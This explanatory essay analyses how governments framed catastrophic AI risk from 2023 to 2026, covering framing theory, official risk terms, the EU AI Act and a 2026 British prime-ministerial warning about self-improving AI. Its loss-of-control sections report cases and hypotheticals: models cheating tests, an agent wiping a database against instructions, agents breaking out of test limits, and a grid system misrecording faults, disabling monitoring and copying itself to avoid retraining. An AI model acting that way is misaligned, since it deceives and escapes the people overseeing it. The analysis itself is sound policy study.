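# How governments have described catastrophic AI risk since 2023

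## Official accounts of AI risk and what framing means

Since 2023, governments have told the public that artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, which many officials call catastrophic risk. Prime ministers have given speeches about it, members of parliament have questioned ministers, and government-appointed scientists have written long assessments. These official accounts of AI risk differ a good deal in which danger they put first.

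The British government described AI risk in two different ways in 2026. In April, two ministers wrote to business leaders about AI models that can find weaknesses in computer systems, work that once took rare expertise. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), is about criminals. In November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His main worry was machines that nobody could control. Both accounts may be accurate, but they stress different parts of the problem and so suggest different culprits and responses, which communication scholars call framing.

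### Framing

*Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman, gives a widely used definition of the term. To frame, he wrote, is to select some parts of what one perceives and make them more salient in a text, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Framing can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage during the cold war. Journalists presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side as the remedy.

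A single sentence can perform all four functions, as in this invented example: "AI companies are recklessly releasing systems they cannot control, and Parliament should make them stop." The problem is that the public is using systems their makers cannot control, and the cause is the companies' decision to release them. "Recklessly" expresses the judgement, and the remedy is for Parliament to make the companies stop. Without "recklessly", most of the judgement disappears, though the call for Parliament to act still implies that somebody is at fault. The sentence also omits criminals, rival states and the systems' benefits. Entman thought such omissions could guide an audience as much as what the writer included.

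Real texts are rarely so complete, and Entman did not require them to be. In his November statement, Burnham clearly identified a problem (AI that improves itself beyond human control) and a remedy (an international agreement). The main cause he gave was that the most advanced models were improving "much faster than anyone expected". He pressed the heads of AI companies for answers but did not say that they had done wrong.

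All of this is emphasis framing, in which speakers select different facts. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes it from equivalence framing, in which speakers word the same fact differently. The classic example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72 per cent chose A. Kahneman and Tversky also described the same options by the number of deaths. Either 400 people would certainly die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

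Entman used this result to show the power of selecting and omitting information, which is a slightly awkward fit because the two versions contain the same information. Similarly, a tester who writes that an AI model refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests reports the same fact as one who writes that it complied with five. But a tester who reports the five failures and a minister who reports the model's usefulness in hospitals have selected different facts.

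Official accounts of AI risk differ almost entirely in emphasis. Brugman and a colleague reviewed political framing experiments and found that about nine in ten of the frames tested were also emphasis frames. Some scholars would like to drop emphasis frames from this research. They argue that if two groups read different facts, their answers may differ because of what they learned rather than because of framing. Brugman replies that politicians seldom confine themselves to rewording, so studying only rewording would miss most of politics. She adds that rewording can inform people too. For example, a speaker who mentions the two-thirds of voters in favour of a policy, and not the third against, gives a hint about her own view. The critics' point still applies to survey experiments about AI risk, which usually measure the combined effect of new information and emphasis.

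### Misuse, misalignment and frontier AI

Some of the framing comes from the vocabulary. *Misuse* means that people use an AI system to do harm. In *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government gave the example of a "bad actor" whom AI helps to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A break-in to a hospital's network by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, is misuse if a criminal ordered it, and misalignment if the agent did it unasked because the hospital's computers would help it finish some harmless job. The break-in is the same either way, but calling it misuse draws attention to the culprit, and calling it misalignment, to how the company trained and tested the system. A third category is ordinary malfunction, such as a chatbot stating the wrong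 drug dose by mistake.

The line between misuse and misalignment is less clear than the hospital example suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a tendency to act in ways that conflict with "human intentions, values, or norms". Under its definition, those humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The criminal's obedient agent is therefore aligned with its user and misaligned with nearly everyone else. A workable rule is to count a case as misuse if a person wanted the harm, whatever the developer intended.

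In October 2023 GO-Science, the British government's science office, used the government's definition of *frontier AI*: highly capable models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The definition covers different models as the technology advances, so a minister who warned of frontier AI in 2023 was referring to very different systems from one who did so in 2026. It also leaves out powerful systems with a single speciality. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* excluded AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because it cannot do a wide enough range of tasks. The summit's organisers, however, said that a few "very specific narrow systems" might pose similar dangers.

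### Four kinds of speaker

The executive, made up of the head of government, the ministers and their departments, can propose laws, spend money and bargain with other states. When its members describe a risk, they usually have a particular action in mind, and their audience depends on that action. Kendall and Jarvis wrote to firms to get them to improve their defences. Burnham was speaking to MPs, but also to AI companies and the governments of the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. Ministers and their offices approve such texts, so readers can take them as policy unless the document includes a notice to the contrary.

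In November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a national AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it grew out of a meeting earlier that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which makes officials its main readers and the public a secondary audience. It says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and aims.

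The AI Security Institute is part of the executive, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and his office posted it the next afternoon, ten minutes after issuing its own press release. The prime minister thus chose when the public would read the letter, however much freedom the directors had over its wording.

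In the British House of Commons, committees of MPs from several parties do much of the work of scrutinising the government. Members agree a committee's reports together, while the chair signs its public letters to ministers and officials, which often consist of questions. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A House of Commons committee then asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. MPs depend on others for facts and sometimes have to wait for them. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the director of the AI Security Institute that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later.

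Two large expert panels summarise research on AI for governments, and the scientists on both have the final say over their texts. One panel produces the *International AI Safety Report*, and its writers had full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts but could not veto them. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes ultimate responsibility for the report, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The other panel is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says that its 40 members serve in their personal capacity and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

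The UN's AI panel works differently from the best-known model, the UN's climate panel. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers, as Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The climate reports take years, but no government can easily disown a summary it has approved. The AI panel can publish within weeks of an event, but no government has committed itself to the findings. Oweke also doubts how independent the panel is, since four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel and the International AI Safety Report are not wholly separate sources, because Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report.

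### Why genre matters

A negotiated declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, contains only what every signatory could accept. A word may be missing because one delegation refused it, even if the others believe the danger is real. Heads of government giving speeches don't need other countries' agreement, so they can describe the danger vividly, and they usually have something to promise.

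In October 2023 the British government published a speech meant to reassure voters about AI and a discussion paper that laid out uncertainties for a summit. In the speech, reported in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, Sunak offered his listeners "the peace of mind that we will keep you safe". The accompanying paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), opens with a notice that it does not represent a policy position of the government, or even the views of the experts who reviewed it. Because the two had different purposes, a reader who treated both as statements of policy would wrongly conclude that the government was confident and unsure in the same month.

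Press releases need particular care because they are written for journalists to quote. The UN panel's release of September 2026 on the Hugging Face break-in contains the line "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but it states further down that the panel's brief does not predict a severe loss of control. Quoting the line without that caveat would make the scientists sound surer than they were. In the British release on the AI Security Institute's first survey of trends, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a minister calls the institute "world-leading", which is praise rather than a finding.

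News coverage mixes speeches and reports. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) carried both the prime minister's call for a treaty-like deal and the institute's technical doubts about current safety methods. To compare official accounts fairly, one has to compare speeches with speeches and reports with reports, or follow a single body across both and expect its tone to change.

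### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: Downing Street note on Sunak's meeting with the heads of three AI companies
- October 2023: Sunak's speech on AI; *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*; US executive order on AI
- November 2023: Bletchley Declaration
- May 2024: Seoul Declaration; interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*
- July 2024: EU AI Act
- January 2025: first *International AI Safety Report*
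- February 2025: Paris summit statement
- July 2025: *America's AI Action Plan*
- October 2025: *International AI Safety Report*, First Key Update
- November 2025: *International AI Safety Report*, Second Key Update
- 18 December 2025: AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report*
- February 2026: second *International AI Safety Report*
- 15 April 2026: Kendall and Jarvis's letter to business leaders
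- 1 July 2026: UN panel, *Preliminary Report*
- 21 September 2026: UN panel's first thematic brief
- 30 November 2026: Burnham's statement to MPs; the AI Security Institute's letter

### Limits of the comparison

The technology changed a great deal over these three and a half years, so if officials sounded more alarmed in 2026 than in 2023, they may have changed their framing or had more to be alarmed about. It is often impossible to tell which from the texts alone. Public statements are also a poor guide to what officials say in private. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his statement, but the public has only his office's short summary of the calls. Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced its readers.

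The heaviest bias is towards English. British texts are plentiful and easy to find, partly because Britain hosted the first summit and its institute helps to run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. A disagreement between two offices in London can therefore look like one among the world's governments. The UN panel runs its website in six languages, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the panel in English in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), but what Chinese officials tell a Chinese audience is much harder for an English reader to follow. Some earlier research did include Chinese documents. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and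 disruptive, but they attached different cultural, political and economic visions to it. That study predates the period covered here, and translation would complicate any update. The usual Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking governments have come to treat as competing terms.

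## Official words for the worst outcomes

Officials have used at least four English terms for the worst that AI might do. *Extinction*, the narrowest, means that every human being dies. *Existential* risk also includes outcomes that some people survive but humanity never recovers from, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. *Catastrophic* risk is broader still and includes disasters from which humanity would recover, such as a pandemic that killed ten million people. *Systemic* risk, a term in EU law, doesn't fit on this scale because it depends on the kind of AI model as well as on the harm.

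### Two leaders quote a warning

The word "extinction" entered two leaders' speeches from a single sentence. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, gathered signatures for that sentence from AI experts, other scientists and public figures (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't give a probability or date, or say how AI would kill everyone or whose fault that would be, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it.

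In her *2023 State of the Union Address* that September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the European Parliament the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. She offered it as evidence of "very real threats", but did not say how likely extinction was or name anyone who might cause it. Her own concern was that AI was moving faster than its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. Much of what she then proposed would have made sense without any threat of extinction. She urged the quick adoption of the AI Act, called for a global expert panel like the UN's climate panel, and offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers.

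Six weeks later Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the same sentence, but only after listing several smaller dangers. He attributed most of these to people, saying that terrorists could use AI to spread destruction and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud or child sexual abuse. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He blamed no one for this and mentioned only a technology, "super intelligence". Elsewhere in the speech he did say that AI companies had incentives to rush, and that governments should not leave them to assess their own work.

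Sunak called losing control of AI unlikely but its consequences "incredibly serious". He told his listeners that they need not lose sleep over it, and that some experts thought it would never happen. This reassurance is consistent with his warning, because probability and severity are separate matters. The EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of the two. A government could reasonably work on an unlikely but severe danger while telling the public not to worry about it. However, Sunak gave no number, so his listeners could not tell whether "unlikely" meant one chance in twenty or one in a million.

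Don Beyer, a member of the US Congress, argued that even a one in a thousand chance of the end of humanity would be too high to ignore, because events with those odds do happen (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). He meant the number as an illustration, and he drew on the worries of "really thoughtful people" such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

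Von der Leyen and Sunak used the word "extinction" only in the words they quoted from experts. By quoting experts, a leader can use a frightening word in public without vouching for it.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In the same speech, Sunak promised to push for the first international statement on the nature of these risks. A week later, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed such a statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but does not use the word "extinction".

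The 2023 Bletchley Declaration warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, but it does not define "catastrophic" in deaths, money or any other terms. "Potential" means only that the harm is possible. The declaration expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI making disinformation worse. It traces the harm to the models' "most significant capabilities", and its phrase "deliberate or unintentional" covers both misuse and misalignment. It accuses no company, country or type of criminal, but it gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

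Scientists from China and Western countries, who had no ministries to consult, went further than the governments at Bletchley. In a 2024 joint statement, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The governments had gone from "serious" only as far as "catastrophic".

When governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, they dropped "catastrophic" too. The Australian government published the three texts from the meeting on one page, titled *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that mentions a "broad range of risks", with an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed on a longer statement about "severe" risks. "Severe" is milder than the adjective used at Bletchley, but the statement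 gives more detail about the danger.

The ministers linked severe risks to specific capabilities a model might have. One was giving meaningful help to "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, who wanted chemical or biological weapons. Another was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Their description did not mention governments' own weapons programmes. The ministers gave no probabilities, but they hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the next summit, in France.

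Readers of a summary of the Seoul summit commitment might have learned about only one of the two kinds of risk. The points at the top of the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, mention biological and chemical weapons. The news service MLex's summary, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), gives models that evade human oversight as its example.

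### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

A summit declaration can leave its adjectives undefined, but a law that puts duties on companies needs a definition. The EU AI Act's main term for large-scale danger is *systemic risk*, and under Article 3 it has three parts:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
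- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The effects must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance as other companies build the model into their products.

*Recital 110*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), gives examples of systemic risk. They include major accidents, help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but also discriminatory content and harm to privacy. One example, a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, is the closest to the term's meaning in finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others. Another repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment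 with human intent". EU law thus puts the loss of control that Sunak called extreme in the same category as biased or false text.

The recital also lists many causes, including misuse, unreliable models, poor security, autonomy and the way a company releases its model. Neither the recital nor the definition gives a probability. The closest phrase is "reasonably foreseeable", which can describe something that will probably never happen.

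The one very large number in the act measures the computation used to train a model and doesn't indicate how many people might die. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. Regulators can apply that test before the model has hurt anyone, which suits a law meant to prevent harm. A separate Code of Practice helps companies with the details.

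### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

The best official source for numbers of deaths is the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could strike Britain. Officials score each emergency from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and an impact of 5 is "catastrophic". In the 2023 edition, that meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that an impact of 3, "moderate", means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. If the bands have not changed since 2023, an impact of 4, "significant", lies between the two.

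Now suppose that a terrorist group uses a frontier AI model to help plan an attack, and that 200 people die.

| Official term | What qualifies | Does the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" impact, National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths, or comparably severe effects of another kind | Not on deaths alone |
| "Catastrophic" harm, Bletchley Declaration | No definition | Arguable |
| "Severe" risk, Seoul ministers | A model that could help non-state groups to get chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight | Yes, if the weapon was chemical or biological |
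| "Systemic" risk, EU AI Act | Large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Only if the attack needed such a model and the harm could spread at scale |
| "Serious incident", EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, even indirectly, to one death | Probably |
| Extinction or existential risk | The end of humanity or of its prospects | No |

One more death would raise Britain's classification from a moderate emergency to a significant one, but would not change any other row. Under the Seoul statement, the choice of weapon matters more than the number of victims. Under the EU's definition, the AI model used matters too. If the terrorists had got the same help from a small, old model, the attack would not count as an example of systemic risk, however many people died.

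The British rating could also change without any more deaths. Officials assess impact in seven dimensions, including essential services, the economy and security, and the most severe consequences drive the score, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026). In 2026 they raised the rating for loss of drinking water to "catastrophic" because they now expected much greater effects on essential services. An attack that killed 200 people and left a large region without water for months might therefore score a 5.

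A 2025 California law, SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" for developers of frontier AI models. This definition helps determine what companies must do, while British planners use their label to decide what to prepare for. The attack's rating on the British scale therefore doesn't show whether it would count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

The British scale works badly for the worst outcomes. An accident that killed 1,001 people and an event that killed everyone would both score 5 for impact. Beyer's figure of one in a thousand would get the lowest score for likelihood, which covers anything below 0.2 per cent, although Beyer gave no time period and officials use two years for attacks and five for accidents. Officials also score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes. Sunak put losing control of AI among such extremes in 2023.

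AI itself has no score because the UK government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a different method. When asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government's 2026 guide still classes AI that way, although it warns that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

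### Should officials keep the words apart?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, recommends in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) that officials, companies and journalists clearly distinguish "catastrophic" from "existential" risks. Its definitions depend on how well governments could cope with an event. Local authorities respond to an emergency and regional ones to a disaster. A catastrophe causes large-scale loss of life or economic damage and requires a response from the highest levels of the state, which at first cannot manage it or manage it badly. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state. By these definitions, an attack that killed 200 people might be a disaster in the United States and a catastrophe in a small country with two hospitals.

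One reason to use separate terms for catastrophic and existential risk is to keep attention on the catastrophic risks. Experts disagree sharply about existential risk, and CNAS feared that this dispute and the debate about bias and discrimination were hiding dangers between the two, such as biological attacks, financial meltdowns and accidental nuclear escalation. Governments already had people working on all of these. An official who dismisses talk of human extinction may still want to know whether AI makes a biological attack easier, but is less likely to ask if the same term covers both dangers.

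Academic writing can blur the difference between catastrophic and existential risk. Bareis and colleagues, who think that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, say an "alarmist" existential-risk narrative framed SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. However, the words they quote from the bill are "catastrophic harms".

Part of CNAS's June 2024 argument is now out of date, however. CNAS described catastrophic risks as less speculative than existential ones and the capabilities behind them as closer to development, and it judged that AI had not yet significantly changed any existing catastrophic risk. By November 2026, Burnham was warning MPs that AI might soon improve itself beyond human control. Officials can still distinguish the two terms, since they describe outcomes of different sizes, but they can no longer assume that the larger outcome is further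 off.

The opposing argument is that without a word as broad as "catastrophic", governments might not agree on any shared statement. A government that fears extinction and one that dismisses it as science fiction can both sign a sentence about catastrophic harm, the second with a biological attack in mind. The best example is the Bletchley Declaration, which both China and the United States endorsed. The nearest thing to a test of the argument came in Seoul, where ministers specified what they meant by severe risks. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement, MLex reported.

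This is weak evidence that more detailed statements attract fewer signatures. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been among the countries at Bletchley, joined the more detailed text. It is also unclear whether China objected to the details. Wasil and Durgin quote Chinese requirements from the same year that providers be careful with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, which is close to the ministers' language on evading oversight. China may have disliked something else, such as the central role the ministers gave to AI safety institutes, since it had not announced plans for a formal one.

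Governments that sign a statement containing a broad word may still have different disasters in mind. This mattered little at Bletchley, where they mainly promised to do research, cooperate and meet again. It would matter a great deal for the thresholds that ministers wanted after Seoul, because someone would have to decide whether a particular model had crossed one.

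## How official documents explain loss of control

Official texts about AI disagree over whether people who quickly regain control ever lost it. A driver whose car skids on ice has lost control of it, even if she straightens out two seconds later. American road-safety officials use the phrase in much this way, and aviation authorities apply it to aircraft that leave their intended flight path. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, found these uses when they searched other industries for a definition that would suit AI, but they found none that did.

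### What counts as losing control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has accompanied the AI Act since July 2025, lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce. It describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is broad because it covers the loss of any one of the three abilities, even temporarily. The word "reliably" means it also covers cases where humans can still do these things some of the time.

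Stix and colleagues point out that, by this test, people have arguably lost control of AI already. They mention models that cheat to get high scores on tests, and a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude both, since it covers only cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

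The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the loosest definition. Under the bill, an AI system is out of control if it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", or does any of six other things, such as behaving contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this definition would include a chatbot that replies in English after its operator told it to use French.

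President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, described loss of control in terms of what a model can do. It required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", powerful models that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model could meet this description before anything had gone wrong. However, the example covers only evasion through deception or obfuscation, and leaves unclear whether the model or a person using it does the evading. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

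China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It described future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A principle gives regulators a goal, but it does not help them decide whether a particular incident counts as loss of control.

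British officials were more cautious in a discussion paper published in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In the introduction they warned of risks that could "threaten global stability and undermine our values", but they called a catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed". They wrote that it would require AI systems to gain, or be given, some control over things like military or financial systems. They added that future AI agents might outdo human experts at political strategy, weapons design or improving themselves, though some experts doubted such agents would ever be built. A forum post from the same week, *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper*, collects these passages, and its writer noticed after a quick skim how often officials called the subject controversial.

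Officials sometimes dropped these caveats when they wrote for another purpose. The UK government's *Introducing AI Safety Institute*, also from 2023, argued for a new public body. It mentions "some experts" who fear that humanity could permanently and catastrophically lose control of advanced systems, but not the many who thought this very unlikely. A few lines later, it states without qualification that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe".

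### Handing over decisions

The British discussion paper describes how humans could lose control without any AI system disobeying them. Officials wrote that "humans may increasingly hand over control of important decisions to AI systems" because of "economic and geopolitical incentives".

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system suggest how to balance supply and demand. The suggestions are good, and waiting for a person to approve each one wastes time and money, so the company lets the system act on them directly. Then it cuts its control-room staff. Competitors do the same to keep their prices down, and after ten years hardly anybody can run a grid by hand. Nobody decided that people should stop running the grid, but each step that led there made sense to the company that took it.

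Officials saw a similar pressure on companies that develop AI. If only one developer adopted strict safety standards, it might fall behind its rivals, so all of them might underinvest in safety even if each would prefer not to. The paper calls this a possible "race to the bottom".

Stix and colleagues argue that such a process could end in disaster because, as companies and governments give AI systems more access and permissions, society may reach what they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, AI systems have, or could obtain, everything they would need to cause a loss of control except a trigger. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger, because even a perfectly aligned system running the power grid could break down.

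Stix and colleagues conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate the probability of any particular scenario. The threat depends largely on whether people keep granting permissions to AI systems. An electricity company could let its system recommend actions but never operate a switch, which is the kind of restriction they suggest. But the company would lose the speed that made the system attractive, and a competitor might not accept the same restriction.

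### Resisting correction

Another explanation is misalignment. The 2023 paper reported that some experts feared advanced AI systems would "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", and that others contested this.

The reasoning does not require a machine that hates people or wants power for its own sake. Suppose the company wanted a reliable supply but trained its grid system to minimise recorded power cuts. The system finds that it can improve its score by misrecording some of the cuts. Engineers who discovered this would retrain it, and it would then record more cuts. If the system can predict that, hiding the false records also helps it keep the recorded number low. So might disabling a monitoring tool, or keeping a spare copy of itself on another computer. A more capable system has more of these options, and it is harder for the engineers to notice when it uses them.

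The EU's code includes most of these steps. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources of loss of control. The American executive order covered only the concealment.

Stix and colleagues' two everyday examples are weak evidence for this explanation. An agent that wipes a database has ignored an instruction but has not tried to stop anyone from correcting it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence, because they got past their test limits by using "an unsanctioned message board", according to the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

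In 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote in a letter to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them. He attributed the warning to the International AI Safety Report and said that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks. He argued that the country still could not ignore them while it was putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure.

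### AI that builds AI

The idea of recursive self-improvement, which officials now discuss, dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. Salvaggio (2026), a sceptic, retells the argument in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

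The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day of Burnham's statement, describes a less dramatic beginning. AI agents already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute calls this growing delegation the automation of AI research and development, and uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which the process needs no human intervention.

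According to the institute, automation could weaken human control in two ways. First, if new models arrive faster, testers have less time to measure what each can do, and companies have less time to develop and test safeguards. Second, the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes its successor. If the grid system in the earlier example helped to train its own replacement, it might pass on its faulty aim, and fewer people would be involved who could notice. The institute says progress could also slow down.

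Some of the evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its products and systems. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration, or a little under ten months of progress, to AI's help with code, "with substantial uncertainty".

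Salvaggio objects that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version, supposedly because it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, hoping to be valued at $1.4 trillion, and seeming close to an "intelligence explosion" may attract investors. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI is speeding up research at all, because the AI Security Institute, which isn't selling shares, has also concluded that it is.

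### The institute's letter

In a four-page letter sent to the prime minister on 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. The Straits Times reports their view that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

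The letter also included figures on the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Length here usually means the time a human expert would need. The institute had earlier found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Over a year, doubling every eight months makes the tasks nearly three times as long, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long. This is strong evidence that AI is getting better at hacking, but only indirect evidence about recursive self-improvement, since a model that can carry out a long cyberattack may still be poor at choosing research projects.

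In their main conclusion, the directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that unless something changes, AI may improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, with "potentially significant" consequences for harm. They were not predicting that people would lose control of AI, and Self (2026), in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*, quotes no probability from them.

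The directors then explained why the government should not wait until it knew more. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of a company achieving recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way". A government unsure about a new medicine can usually delay approval until the trials are finished. If the directors are right, delay may not help here, because the decisive evidence would appear only once the problem had begun.

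### From the letter to the press release

The Prime Minister's Office drew on this advice in its press release of 30 November. On several points the two texts diverge.

| Point | Letter | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models" | "AI advances towards systems that could build themselves without human control" |
| How close it is | Recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |
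| How sure the speaker is | "highly uncertain" | "it looks like we could be approaching" the moment, in the summary; no hedge in Burnham's quoted words |
| Whether safeguards will work | "no reliable evidence" that current ones will be adequate for much more capable systems | AI could improve itself in ways "we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control" |
| When people would know | Perhaps only once it is under way | Not discussed |

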